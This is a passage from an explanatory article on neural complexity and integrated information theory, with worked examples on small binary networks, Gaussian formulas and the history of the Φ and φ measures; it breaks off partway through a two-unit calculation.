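# Neural complexity and integrated information: measuring how far a network is both unified and differentiated

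## What does it mean for a network to be both integrated and differentiated?

Neural complexity and integrated information measure how far the parts of a network behave differently from one another while still acting as a whole. The network may be a piece of cortex, a logic circuit or an artificial neural network. Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman introduced neural complexity in *A measure for brain complexity* (1994). They wanted to capture how local areas in the brains of higher vertebrates differ in anatomy and physiology but work together during perception and behaviour. Work on integrated information began in 2003 as part of a theory of consciousness, and the definition has changed several times since.

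Differentiation means that a system has many distinct states because its parts do different things. Integration means that the parts depend on one another, so the whole can't be described by describing each part separately. *A probabilistic study of neural complexity* (Buzzi and Zambotti, 2009) describes the 1994 measure as intended to capture high levels of both. The two are hard to combine because the easiest way to get one eliminates the other.

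### Coins, copies and a mixture

The examples here are systems of six units, each either on or off. A unit is one part of the system as the analyst has divided it, such as a neuron or a logic gate. A state of the system is one complete pattern of which units are on and which are off.

In the first system, the coins, each of the six units is a fair coin that lands independently of the others, so the system has 64 possible states. In the second, the copies, all six units show the result of a single coin, so there are only two possible states. In the third, the mixture, units A, B and C are independent coins, while D is on exactly when A and B differ, E when B and C differ, and F when A and C differ. The mixture has eight possible states because A, B and C determine D, E and F.

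A digital camera's sensor is similar to the coins. In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi (2004) imagines the sensor as a million on/off photodiodes, which together have 2^1,000,000 possible states. The photodiodes do not interact, so cutting the chip into a million pieces would not change the camera's performance.

Entropy measures the uncertainty about a variable's state, in bits. Its formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p runs over the probabilities of the possible states. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die log₂ 6, or about 2.59 bits. The six coins together have 6 bits, the mixture 3 and the copies 1, so entropy ranks the coins highest. Entropy depends only on the number of possible states and their probabilities, so a million disconnected photodiodes have the same entropy as a connected system with the same number of equally likely states.

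Two further quantities register dependence. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one set of units gives about another set:

I(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(AB).

Total correlation is the sum of all the units' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole.

Suppose two units are each on half the time and agree 90% of the time. The states "both on" and "both off" then have probability 0.45 each, and the two mismatched states have probability 0.05 each. Each unit alone has an entropy of 1 bit. The pair has an entropy of 1.469 bits, compared with 2 bits if the units were independent. The mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1.469 = 0.531 bits, so observing one unit reduces the uncertainty about the other from 1 bit to 0.469 bits. For two units, total correlation is the same as mutual information, so it is also 0.531 bits. Units that agreed only 10% of the time would give the same figures,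 because each unit's state would predict the other's equally well.

With more than two units, mutual information and total correlation can differ. If six units are all copies of one fair random bit, the mutual information between one unit and the other five is 1 bit, but the total correlation is 6 − 1 = 5 bits.

| System | Distinct states | Entropy (bits) | Total correlation (bits) | Mutual information between two halves (bits) |
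|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 64 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 or 3, depending on the split |
| Copies | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Total correlation ranks the copies highest. In these examples, each unit alone is a fair coin, so entropy and total correlation always add up to 6, and they rank the systems in opposite orders. Correlation between pairs of units also ranks the copies highest, since it is perfect in the copies and zero in the mixture. Any two of the mixture's units are statistically independent, so checking pairs cannot distinguish the mixture from six independent coins. The dependence appears only in groups of three or more units.

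The mixture has the highest value in the last column. Half of the coins gives no information about the other half. Half of the copies gives 1 bit, however many units it contains, because the whole system has only 1 bit of information. In the mixture, A, B and E together determine C, D and F, which gives 3 bits of mutual information. Six of the ten ways to split the mixture into two groups of three give 3 bits, and the other four give 2 bits. The value is high only when each half has many possible states and those states give information about the other half. Neural complexity, or C_N, averages the mutual information between a subset and the rest of the system for each subset size, then sums the averages.

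### How the units affect one another

Everything so far concerns patterns of activity, but different wiring can produce the same pattern. In a feed-forward network, signals travel in one direction and a unit's output never comes back to influence it, whereas a recurrent network has loops that let this happen. The mixture is feed-forward if A, B and C drive D, E and F, but the table above would be the same for any wiring that produced the same activity.

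Measures of integrated information describe a system's wiring by its transition probabilities, which give the probability of each next state from every current state. In *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, Balduzzi and Tononi (2008) use a recurrent system of three AND gates, in which each gate turns on if the other two were both on at the previous step. If the state is written as three digits, with 1 for on and 0 for off, then 110 leads to 001, 101 to 010, 011 to 100, and 111 to itself. The other four states all lead to 000. Each transition has probability 1, but noisy gates would spread the probability over several next states. A full table for *n* binary units has 2ⁿ rows and 2ⁿ columns. The usual set-up also assumes that time moves in discrete steps, that the next state depends only on the present one, and that, given the present state, each unit updates independently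 of the others.

An experimenter can fill in the whole table by setting the gates to each of the eight states in turn and recording what follows. Only watching the system may not be enough. If the AND gates start in any state except 111, they reach 000 within two steps and stay there. A recording made after that contains only one state, so its entropy is zero, and so is every measure that relies on the recorded statistics.

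Intervention also distinguishes causation from correlation. The two units that agree 90% of the time share 0.531 bits of mutual information whether A drives B, B drives A, or a hidden unit drives both and each matches it about 95% of the time. If A is set at random, regardless of what normally controls it, B will still match it 90% of the time only if A drives B. Tononi's "effective information" formalises this test. It replaces the outputs of one group of units with random noise, measures how much information the other group's response carries about that noise, and then repeats the procedure in the opposite direction. If A drives B, the effective information is 0.531 bits from A to B and zero from B to A. If a hidden unit drives both, it is zero in both directions.

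*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) builds intervention into its definition of integrated information. Its transition probabilities describe what happens when someone puts the system into each state, and all states are weighted equally so that the result does not depend on which ones an observer happened to record. States the system would never enter by itself therefore count as much as those it occupies all the time. Nobody can put a living brain into each of its possible states, and the vast majority of studies surveyed in the review *Consciousness and complexity* (2021), 159 of them, relied on observation. Such studies need extra methods to reduce the risk of mistaking the effect of a common driver for real interaction.

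### Cuts and the weakest link

A partition divides the units into groups, and a bipartition divides them into two. When calculating neural complexity, the analyst uses a bipartition only to sort the units before comparing their statistics. Integrated information requires the analyst to cut the system along the bipartition, by replacing the influences that cross between groups with noise, and then compare the damaged system with the intact one.

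How integrated a system appears depends on where it is cut. Suppose four units form two pairs, where each unit copies its partner's previous state and the pairs are not connected. Balduzzi and Tononi compute that the present state of all four gives 4 bits about the previous state. Each pair gives 2 bits on its own, so a cut between the pairs loses no information. A cut that splits a pair would lose some and make the system look like a single whole. Analysts therefore look for the minimum information partition, the cut that loses the least information under a stated rule. Pedro Mediano, Anil Seth and Adam Barrett describe it in *Measuring Integrated Information* (2018) as the "weakest link". The rule normally corrects for size, because otherwise the search would favour cutting off a very small group, which can never share more information than its own entropy allows.

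Newer versions of the theory use directed cuts, which remove influence in a stated direction. In *System Integrated Information* (2023), by William Marshall and colleagues, a cut can remove each group's inputs from the rest of the system, its outputs to the rest, or both. The first layer of a feed-forward network receives nothing from later layers, so a cut that removes only influence from later layers to the first changes nothing, and the network's integrated information is zero.

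### From the 1994 measure to the present one

Neural complexity, as defined in 1994, measured only the statistics of activity. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, trace the link with consciousness to Tononi and Edelman's 1998 hypothesis that every experience is both a single whole and one of a vast number of possible experiences, and that the neural activity behind it should have the same two properties. Tononi and Sporns in 2003, and Tononi in 2004, added noise injection and the search for the weakest link, and obtained one value for a system whose statistics stay constant over time. Balduzzi and Tononi's 2008 version gave each state of a system its own value. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, presented a third version that required causes and effects inside the system, so feed-forward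 networks, which could still score high under the 2008 version, scored zero. Albantakis and colleagues published the fourth version in 2023, with a new measure of the difference between probability distributions and an explicit account of how the causes and effects of different subsets overlap. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026), in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, refined it by requiring that a system's present state leave alternatives open as well as favour one of them. A fully deterministic system leaves none open, so the three AND gates, taken gate by gate, now score zero.

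Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with these quantities. According to Albantakis and colleagues, an experience is identical to a system's structure of causes and effects, and a single number measures how much of it there is. Other researchers dispute this, and Barrett and colleagues describe a weaker form of the theory that treats such measures only as correlates of consciousness in particular experiments.

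### One word and two symbols that change meaning

The 1994 paper calls total correlation "integration" and the independence of the parts "segregation". By that definition, the six copies are the most integrated system in the table above. From here on, "integration" has only its general meaning, the dependence of the parts on one another, and "total correlation" refers to the 1994 quantity.

The Greek letters are used even less consistently. In 2004 Tononi used Φ for the value of a whole system, and in 2008 Balduzzi and Tononi used φ for it. Oizumi and colleagues then used φ for a single mechanism, meaning any set of units with a causal role inside the system, and Φ for the system itself. In 2023 φ, now with a subscript, again referred to the system, and Φ took on a new meaning. Mediano, Seth and Barrett also list several measures for recorded data that use the symbol Φ, some with a tilde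 or an asterisk. These measures compute information loss in different ways, so two papers can both report a "Φ" and have measured different things.

The terms here follow the 2023 version of integrated information theory. System integrated information, φ, is the amount of cause–effect power a system loses under its minimum partition. Cause–effect power is the degree to which the system's present state constrains its own previous and next states. A complex is a set of units whose φ exceeds that of every set overlapping it. In a three-unit example from Albantakis and colleagues, the complex is a pair of units with a φ of 0.17, compared with 0.13 for all three units and 0.04 for one member of the pair alone. Structure integrated information, Φ, is a sum over the irreducible causal distinctions within a complex and the irreducible relations among them. Each distinction links a subset of units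 to a cause and an effect. Before 2023, Φ usually meant a single system-level value, closer to today's φ.

The current φ and Φ are measured in ibits, which differ from Shannon bits, the unit of entropy and mutual information. Mutual information averages the logarithm of a probability ratio over all states, whereas the formula for ibits multiplies the logarithm by the probability of one particular state. A φ of 0.17 ibits is therefore not the same amount as a mutual information of 0.17 bits.

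## How does neural complexity work, and why is it low for both order and disorder?

Neural complexity, C_N, compares the dependence among all the units of a system with the dependence within its smaller subsets. *A measure for brain complexity* describes a system as complex if its units are nearly statistically independent within small subsets but clearly dependent within large ones. The definition of C_N starts from total correlation, which measures how far a set of units departs from independence.

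Let T be the total correlation of a system of n units, and let ⟨T⟩ₖ be the average total correlation of all its subsets of k units. Then

C_N = Σ [(k/n)T − ⟨T⟩ₖ], with k running from 1 to n − 1.

The term (k/n)T is the total correlation that a subset of k units would have if dependence grew in proportion to size. A system scores high when its subsets have much less than this, because the missing dependence then exists only in larger groups.

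The six coins have no total correlation, so every shortfall is 0 and C_N is 0. The six copies have a total correlation of 5 bits, but even pairs have most of their proportional share. Any k copies have a total correlation of k − 1 bits, compared with a proportional share of 5k/6, so the shortfall is only 1 − k/6 and C_N is 2.5 bits. The mixture has a smaller total correlation, 3 bits, but its pairs have none. Its shortfalls for subsets of one to five units are 0.5, 1, 1.3, 1 and 0.5 bits, which add up to a C_N of 4.3 bits.

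### The same quantity as mutual information

C_N also has a form that uses mutual information. To get there, write each total correlation as separate entropies minus a joint entropy. Each unit belongs to the same fraction of the subsets of size k, so the separate entropies in those subsets add up, on average, to k/n of their sum for the whole system. They cancel, which leaves

C_N = Σ [⟨H⟩ₖ − (k/n)H],

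where H is the entropy of the whole system and ⟨H⟩ₖ is the average entropy of its subsets of size k.

For subsets of size k, the mutual information between a subset and the rest of the system averages ⟨H⟩ₖ + ⟨H⟩ₙ₋ₖ − H. Adding up these averages for every k from 1 to n − 1 includes each ⟨H⟩ₖ twice and subtracts H n − 1 times. The entropy formula includes each ⟨H⟩ₖ once and subtracts H (n − 1)/2 times, because that is what the fractions k/n add up to. It is therefore exactly half as large:

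C_N = ½ Σ ⟨I⟩ₖ, with k running from 1 to n − 1,

where ⟨I⟩ₖ is the average mutual information between a subset of k units and the rest.

The ½ corrects for double counting. In a system of four units, splitting off one unit is the same as splitting off the other three, so sizes 1 and 3 have the same average, and one can count size 1 at full weight and drop size 3. Size 2 doesn't pair with a different size, so it keeps its weight of ½. Some statements of the formula add up the averages from 1 to n/2, which gives the middle size full weight whenever n is even. For four copies of one bit, that sum is 2 bits, while the total-correlation formula gives 1.5. This discrepancy doesn't arise when n is odd, because there is no middle size.

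Averaging within each size also keeps the middle sizes from dominating. A system of 20 units has 184,756 subsets of ten units but only 20 single units, and C_N gives the two averages equal weight. Buzzi and Zambotti describe the procedure as drawing a subset size at random, with all sizes equally likely, and then drawing a random subset of that size. They compare it with a measure that weights every subset equally. In a large system, subsets much smaller or larger than half the system contribute almost nothing to that measure.

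### Five systems of four units

With four binary units, the whole calculation can be done by hand. In each of these systems, every unit on its own is equally likely to be in either state.

| System | Entropy (bits) | Total correlation (bits) | ⟨I⟩₁ (bits) | ⟨I⟩₂ (bits) | C_N (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent bits | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four copies of one bit | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
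| Three free bits and their parity | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Two independent copied pairs | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| a, b, a XOR b, a | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.83 |

In the parity system, the fourth unit is on when an odd number of the other three are on. In the last system, a and b are independent bits, the third unit is on when they differ (a XOR b), and the fourth copies a. C_N is ⟨I⟩₁ plus half of ⟨I⟩₂.

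In every system except the independent bits, any single unit has 1 bit of mutual information with the other three, because those three determine it. These systems therefore differ in C_N only because of their splits into two and two. Any such split of the copies gives 1 bit. For the two copied pairs, separating one pair from the other gives 0 bits, and each of the two splits that break up both pairs gives 2 bits, for an average of 1.33. For the last system, the split that puts a and its copy on one side gives 1 bit, and each of the other two gives 2 bits, for an average of 1.67.

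The copied pairs score higher than both the copies and the parity system, even though nothing connects one pair to the other. C_N averages over splits, so the two splits with high values more than make up for the one that gives zero. A high C_N therefore doesn't guarantee that the units form a single whole. Integrated information is measured at the weakest link, so it would be zero for this system.

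The copies and the parity system tie at 1.5 bits, although their organisation is opposite. Each copy carries the same information as the others, so looking at one unit reveals the state of all four. In the parity system, any three units are completely independent, and the dependence exists only among all four together. The total-correlation formula shows how they arrive at the same number:

| Subset size | Copies: share − actual | Parity: share − actual |
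|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 − 0 = 0.75 | 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.25 − 2 = 0.25 | 0.75 − 0 = 0.75 |

The shortfalls are the same three numbers in reverse order, so the two systems tie. They tie at any size, because every split of either system gives 1 bit, and both therefore have a C_N of (n − 1)/2. *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2019) introduces a different measure, the O-information, that separates the two cases. It is positive when redundancy (information that several units each carry on their own) dominates and negative when synergy (information available only when several units are read together) dominates. It is +2 bits for the four copies and −2 bits for the four-unit parity system. *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* (Varley, 2024)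 finds that synergy requires a balance similar to the one that produces a high C_N, but the tie means that a given value of C_N could come from redundancy or from synergy.

The 1994 paper called high total correlation "a necessary although not sufficient condition" for complexity, and these examples support that. Since a subset's total correlation can't be negative, C_N cannot exceed T(n − 1)/2. The parity system reaches this limit. The copies have three times as much total correlation but the same C_N, because their subsets also have high total correlation, which is subtracted when computing C_N.

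One variant of the formula breaks the tie. *Neuronal avalanche dynamics and functional connectivity elucidate information propagation in vitro* credits its formula to the 1994 paper but uses (k − 1)/(n − 1) in place of k/n, and divides the sum by n. A single unit has a total correlation of zero, and in this variant its proportional share is also zero. The copies then have exactly their proportional share at every size, so they score 0. The parity system scores 0.25 bits, the XOR system 0.21 and the copied pairs 0.17. The variant therefore changes the ranking as well as the scale, moving the parity system from a tie for third place to first. Anyone comparing published values of "neural complexity" has to check which formula produced them.

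### How low is low?

If order means that every unit is frozen in one state, all the entropies are zero and so is C_N. If it means that the units vary but always agree, as the copies do, C_N is positive, and whether it counts as low depends on the size of the system. The mutual information between two groups of binary units can't exceed the number of units in the smaller group, so C_N can't exceed n²/8 bits when n is even. Four copies have a C_N of 1.5 bits, which isn't low against a limit of 2, but a hundred copies have only 49.5 bits against a limit of 1,250. The contrast between synchronised and complex systems is therefore weak in toy examples and gets stronger as systems grow.

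The same dependence on size makes raw values of C_N misleading for comparing systems with different numbers of units. One copied pair has a C_N of 0.5 bits, while two independent copied pairs have 1.67 bits, more than three times as much. Adding a constant third unit to a single copied pair raises C_N from 0.5 to 0.67 bits, although the new unit carries no information.

Buzzi and Zambotti remove this effect by adding a factor of 1/(n + 1). Their formula sums over all subsets, including both sides of each split, so their value equals 2C_N/(n + 1). A copied pair then scores 1/3 bit, with or without the dead unit, and two independent pairs score 2/3 bit. They prove that the corrected value for a group of independent systems is always the sum of the systems' separate values. The 1994 paper had no such factor and did not need one because, as Buzzi and Zambotti note, it did not compare systems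 of different sizes.

After the correction, n copies score (n − 1)/(n + 1) bits. This approaches 1 bit as n grows, so adding more copies soon makes little difference, while the highest possible score grows in proportion to n. This is probably the clearest sense in which C_N is low for a fully synchronised system.

### The Gaussian version

Real neurons and most artificial ones have graded activity, and estimating the probability of every joint state of even a few dozen units takes an impossible amount of data. Most work on C_N therefore assumes that the activity follows a multivariate Gaussian distribution, the many-variable form of the bell curve. The covariance matrix, which lists how much each unit varies and how much each pair varies together, then determines every entropy. Barnett, Buckley and Bullock (2011), in *A Graph Theoretic Interpretation of Neural Complexity*, give the formula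 as

C_N = ½ Σ [⟨ln |Ω|⟩ₖ − (k/n) ln |Ω|].

Ω is the covariance matrix and |Ω| is its determinant. ⟨ln |Ω|⟩ₖ is the average log-determinant of the smaller matrices formed by keeping only the rows and columns of k units. The Gaussian entropy also contains a constant for each unit, but these constants cancel. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

The smaller matrices have to come from the activity of the whole network. Barnett and colleagues say that an earlier analysis, by De Lucia and colleagues in 2005, appears to have treated each subset as a separate network with no input from the rest. They argue that this defeats the purpose of the measure, which is to find out how a subset behaves as part of the system.

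For two units with a correlation of r, the formula reduces to −¼ ln(1 − r²) nats, which is 0.10 bits at r = 0.5, 0.60 bits at r = 0.9, and 1.41 bits at r = 0.99. The value grows without limit as r approaches 1. The same happens with any number of equally correlated units, because two identical continuous variables share an infinite amount of information. So the Gaussian C_N does not fall when all the units become exact copies of one another. In a simulation, each unit's separate noise normally keeps correlations below 1, but a network with very strong coupling can still get a high value from near-perfect synchrony.

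The Gaussian formula also captures only linear dependence between pairs of units, because the covariance matrix records no other kind of dependence. The units of the parity system are pairwise uncorrelated, so applying the formula to recordings of them would give 0 instead of 1.5 bits. For the mixture, it would give 0 instead of 4.3 bits.

### What kind of wiring gives a high value?

To learn which features of the brain's anatomy would produce complex activity, Tononi, Sporns and Edelman simulated areas of the cortex in the 1994 paper and varied the wiring. C_N was high in networks with dense connections, strong local connections that bound cells into groups, patchy connections between those groups, and many reciprocal connections, where two units send signals to each other.

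In *Theoretical Neuroanatomy* (2000), Sporns, Tononi and Edelman used an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly altered networks and kept the ones with higher C_N. The selected networks had densely linked groups of units, with sparse and reciprocal connections between the groups. In *The correlation between white-matter microstructure and the complexity of spontaneous brain activity*, Fernández, Ríos-Lago and colleagues report that a network modelled on the macaque visual cortex had the highest complexity in this line of simulations.

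Fernández and colleagues also looked for a link between wiring and complexity in living people. They scanned 14 women, most of them in their sixties or seventies, and found that more complex brain signals went with better-preserved nerve fibres in several tracts, including part of the bundle that joins the two hemispheres. Their result fits the general idea that a complex brain needs good connections, but it doesn't test C_N because they measured complexity with the Lempel–Ziv method, which counts the distinct patterns in a single signal.

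#### An error in the covariance

The simulations had to compute the covariance matrix of a network's activity from its wiring. In the 1994 model, each unit's activity was a weighted sum of the other units' activity plus fresh random noise. *Neural complexity and structural connectivity* (Barnett and Buckley, 2009) described an ambiguity in this model. The 2011 paper by Barnett and colleagues calls it an error in calculating the covariance matrix.

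The error is easy to correct, but the corrected model behaves in a way that its inventors can hardly have wanted. Suppose that two units drive each other with a weight of w, and that signals take one time step to arrive. Each unit's activity is now w times the other's previous activity, plus its own noise. The two never share a source of noise at the same moment, so their present states are uncorrelated and C_N is zero, however strongly they interact. Barnett and colleagues consider the discrete-time model too unrealistic to keep, and they replace it with a continuous one, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. In this model each unit's activity constantly decays towards zero while noise and input from the other units push it around. The covariance matrix is the solution of

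2Ω = Id + WᵀΩ + ΩW,

where W is the matrix of connection weights, Wᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged, and Id is the identity matrix. A solution of this kind describes the network only if the weights are small enough for activity to settle into a steady pattern.

With w = 0.4 in both directions, the two units now have a correlation of 0.4 and a C_N of 0.044 nats. The numbers from the 1994 simulations therefore can't be relied on as they stand, and the important question is whether the simulations' conclusions about wiring still hold when the model changes.

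#### Reciprocal connections, then triangles

To find out, Barnett and colleagues worked out an approximation that gives C_N directly from the weights when connections are weak. Its largest part is

((n + 1)/48) Σ (wᵢⱼ² + wᵢⱼwⱼᵢ),

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from unit i to unit j, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different units. The first term in the brackets counts every connection. The second is zero unless the connection has a partner going the other way.

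For two units with a single connection of weight w, C_N is approximately w²/16. Adding a return connection of the same weight quadruples this to w²/4. For w = 0.4, the exact values are 0.0094 and 0.044 nats, close to the approximate 0.01 and 0.04. No other arrangement of two connections yields more than the sum of their separate contributions. When one unit drives two others, for instance, the contributions only add.

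The signs of the weights also matter. If unit 1 excites unit 2 and unit 2 inhibits unit 1 equally strongly, the two terms cancel. The exact covariance equation agrees with the approximation here, giving zero correlation and zero C_N for any weight. C_N is zero even though the units constantly affect each other in a feedback loop, because it is based on their simultaneous activity, which is uncorrelated.

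The next part of the approximation involves groups of three units:

((n + 1)/96) Σ (3wᵢⱼwⱼₖwᵢₖ + wᵢⱼwⱼₖwₖᵢ).

Barnett and colleagues call both of these patterns 3-cycles, but only the second is a loop. In the first, i drives both j and k, and j also drives k, so signals never return to where they started. In the second, influence runs from i to j to k and back to i. If all the weights are drawn at random from the same distribution, each triangle of either kind adds the same amount on average. The coefficients differ only because the sum counts every loop three times. Larger cycles appear at later stages of the approximation and have less and less effect.

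The approximation partly explains the simulations. Dense wiring means more connections, reciprocal connections count extra, and tightly knit local groups contain many triangles. The features that the 1994 paper picked out therefore still raise C_N in the corrected model, at least when connections are weak and mostly excitatory. The approximation also makes the measure seem less mysterious than talk of balancing segregation and integration suggests, since for weak coupling C_N depends mostly on the number of connections and short cycles.

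#### Is there a peak between order and disorder?

If C_N is highest for networks that strike a balance, it should peak somewhere between a regular network and a random one. Barnett and colleagues tested this on units arranged in a ring, where the chance of a connection is multiplied by a constant factor below 1 with each step of distance. When the factor is small, units connect almost entirely to near neighbours, and when it is close to 1, distance hardly matters and the network is random. The average number of connections stays the same as the factor changes.

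Without rescaling the weights, C_N peaks at intermediate randomness only if inhibition predominates, and then only for some combinations of weights and connection density. In a mostly excitatory network, C_N falls steadily as the wiring becomes more random. The number of triangles peaks in between, when the factor is 1/3, but the number of reciprocal connections falls throughout and has a larger effect. Barnett and colleagues point out that most connections in the mammalian cortex are thought to be excitatory, so this condition may exclude the system the measure was meant for. Inhibition may predominate in some early sensory areas, such as the olfactory bulb.

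The peak returns if one rescales every network's weights so that the matrix W always has the same spectral radius (the size of its largest eigenvalue, a rough gauge of overall coupling strength). In simulations of 30 units, with about 80% of the connections excitatory, C_N then peaked at intermediate distances as long as each unit had fewer than about five incoming connections on average. Rescaling is a reasonable way to compare the pattern of wiring separately from its strength, but it is the analyst's choice, and here it determines whether there is a peak.

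Barranca (2025), in *Distance-dependent connectivity in the brain facilitates high dynamical and structural complexity*, found a peak in a larger and more realistic model. It has nine cortical regions of 100 neurons each on a three-by-three grid, and connections between regions become less likely with distance. Barranca applied the approximation from Barnett and colleagues to the wiring between regions and got the highest values when connections reached over intermediate distances. A separate measure of the simulated neurons' activity was high over a similar range, where the activity was also approximately Gaussian, as the approximation assumes. The model divides the strength of each connection between regions by the receiving neuron's number of inputs. This is another kind of rescaling, so the result doesn't settle whether a peak would appear without rescaling.

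### Signals from outside

So far, the network has been treated as isolated, with only noise coming in. In *A complexity measure for selective matching of signals by the brain* (1996), Tononi, Sporns and Edelman extended C_N to networks that receive signals from their surroundings. Their "matching complexity" reflects the change in C_N when the signals arrive, and is meant to show how well the network's internal correlations fit the statistical structure of its input. In a simulated cortical area, matching was low when the internal connections were random and high after the researchers changed them to strengthen the correlations that the input produced.

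## What does integrated information measure that neural complexity does not?

Integrated information measures how far the present state of a whole system constrains its previous and next states, beyond what its parts do separately. It is calculated at the system's weakest split, whereas neural complexity averages over all the splits. It also follows causes and effects from one moment to the next, while neural complexity compares the parts at a single moment. Finally, integrated information depends on what follows when an experimenter puts the system into each possible state. Neural complexity describes only the states that the system happens to visit.

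### The weakest split instead of the average

Two copied pairs have a C_N of 1.67 bits even when the pairs are independent of each other. If the pairs are linked so that they agree 90% of the time instead of half the time, the mutual information across the split that separates them rises from zero to 0.53 bits. But across each of the two splits that break up both pairs, it drops from 2 bits to 1.47, because linking the pairs reduces the entropy of the whole system. Together these drops are larger than the gain, so C_N falls.

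| How often the pairs agree | Split between the pairs (bits) | Splits that break up both pairs (bits) | C_N (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 0 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.47 | 1.58 |
| 100% (four copies of one bit) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Splitting off a single unit gives 1 bit in every row, so no split gives less than the one between the pairs. Linking the pairs lowers C_N but raises the minimum from 0 to 1 bit. The minimum is zero whenever some split separates two groups that share no information, however much information the units within each group share.

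The analyst has to try every cut to be sure of finding the weakest. In Balduzzi and Tononi's example of two unconnected pairs, a cut through both pairs gives 4 bits, the same as the whole system, while the cut between the pairs gives zero.

A minimum, however, ignores how well integrated the system is everywhere else. If one weak link joins two large, densely connected groups, that link limits the score of the whole system. The theory therefore also requires a separate score for each group.

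### Cause and effect instead of correlation

In a loop of two units, A and B, each unit copies the other's previous state at each step and gets it right 75% of the time. Once the loop has been running for a while, its four joint states are equally likely, so C_N is zero. But the loop's present state gives 0.38 bits of information about its next state, which only a measure that compares different moments can detect.

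Comparing a network's successive states isn't enough to show whether it is unified without also searching for its weakest link. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (Tanabe, 2026) examines networks in which every unit copies exactly one unit and is copied by exactly one. Three units allow six such wirings. In one, each unit copies itself; in three, two units copy each other and the third copies itself; in the other two, all three units form a ring. If copying is 75% reliable, the mutual information between successive states is 0.57 bits in all six networks. When all the units are on, the networks also have the same probabilities for every next state. Yet φ is 0.49 ibits for the two rings and zero for the other four networks, because each of those four has a cut that severs no actual connection.

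Integrated information also requires influence in both directions, so a network without loops has a φ of zero. Since 2014, the theory has used the smaller of two values, one for causes and one for effects.

### Imposed states instead of recorded ones

The theory first measured causal influence by effective information, which Tononi writes, for two groups of units A and B, as

EI(A→B) = I(Aᵐᵃˣ; B),

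where Aᵐᵃˣ stands for random noise in place of A's outputs. The result covers every effect that A could have on B, including effects that would never occur if the system ran undisturbed. It can't exceed the largest entropy that either group could have.

The result for the three AND gates depends heavily on whether it is calculated from recorded states or from all the states an experimenter could impose. Once the gates have settled into 000, a recording of them has no entropy. But only four of the eight states that could be imposed lead to 000, so finding the gates in 000 rules out half of the possible previous states, which is 1 bit of information. Only one state, 110, leads to 001, so finding the gates in 001 gives 3 bits.

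Intervention also distinguishes a silent unit from a disabled one. Albantakis and colleagues analyse a network of five units, three of which are off, and find that all five form a complex. They then fix one of the silent units off, so that nothing can turn it on. The complex shrinks to the other four units, even though a recording of that moment would be the same in both cases.

### From one number for a system to one for each state

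In the 2003 and 2004 version, the analyst adds the effective information in both directions across each bipartition. The weakest link is the bipartition with the lowest total relative to the largest entropy that its smaller group could have. The reported value is that bipartition's total, without the adjustment for size. Because the two directions are added, influence in one direction is enough for a positive value. Tononi's 2004 examples include a chain of four units and a network in which one unit drives three others, and both have a value of 10 bits.

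Balduzzi and Tononi calculate a separate value of integrated information, φ, for each state of a system. From the system's present state, they work out how likely each previous state is, assuming that all were equally likely beforehand. They then do the same for each part separately, treating input from the other parts as noise. φ is the relative entropy between the whole system's distribution and the parts' combined distribution, so it measures how much information is lost when the parts are considered separately. In networks whose units fire after receiving at least two signals, φ was low when no units or nearly all units were active, and highest in between.

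This version measured only causes, so two units still formed a system with a φ of 1 bit when one copied the other. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi's 2014 version required effects as well as causes. The 2023 version kept that requirement but replaced comparisons of whole probability distributions with a calculation for one selected cause state and one selected effect state. Mayner and colleagues then refined it by adding an upper limit.

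### Calculating φ for a two-unit loop

The loop of A and B is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose copying is 75% reliable and both units are on, a state written as 11. Tanabe solves this case exactly and gets the same values from PyPhi, a software package for calculating integrated information.

#### Transition probabilities

The calculation starts with the transition probabilities of a chosen set of units. Units outside the set are background. The analyst holds them in their current states to calculate effects, and averages over their possible previous states to calculate causes, weighting each previous state by its probability given the current state of all units. The loop has no background units. From state 11, each unit stays on with probability 0.75, so the loop stays in that state with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625.

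#### The selected cause and effect

Next, the analyst finds the effect state that the present state favours most strongly. For each possible next state, this means calculating

p log₂(p/q),

where p is its probability given the present state and q is its average probability over all possible present states, each counted equally. The logarithm, which the theory calls informativeness, is positive if the present state makes the next state more likely than chance. The factor p, called selectivity, reduces the result if probability is spread over many states.

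| Next state | p | q | p log₂(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.5625 | 0.25 | 0.658 |
| 10 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | −0.078 |
| 01 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | −0.078 |
| 00 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | −0.125 |

The selected effect state is 11, with 0.658 ibits. The four products add up to 0.377, which in this symmetrical loop is the mutual information between successive states in bits. A value in ibits is only the largest product, so it can be higher than the corresponding value in bits.

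The cause side uses a similar product, the probability that a given state came before the present one times the logarithm of the factor by which that earlier state raises the probability of the present one. In the loop, the selected cause state is also 11 and the value is again 0.658 ibits. In a larger network with outside influences, the selected cause and effect states may differ from the actual previous and next states.

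#### The cuts

The analyst now tries every directed cut into two or more groups, replacing the severed influences with noise. The loop has only two connections, so there are three different cuts. A unit that has lost its input is on with probability 0.5 instead of 0.75. The loss from a cut is p log₂(p/r), where p is the probability of the selected state in the intact system and r is its probability after the cut.

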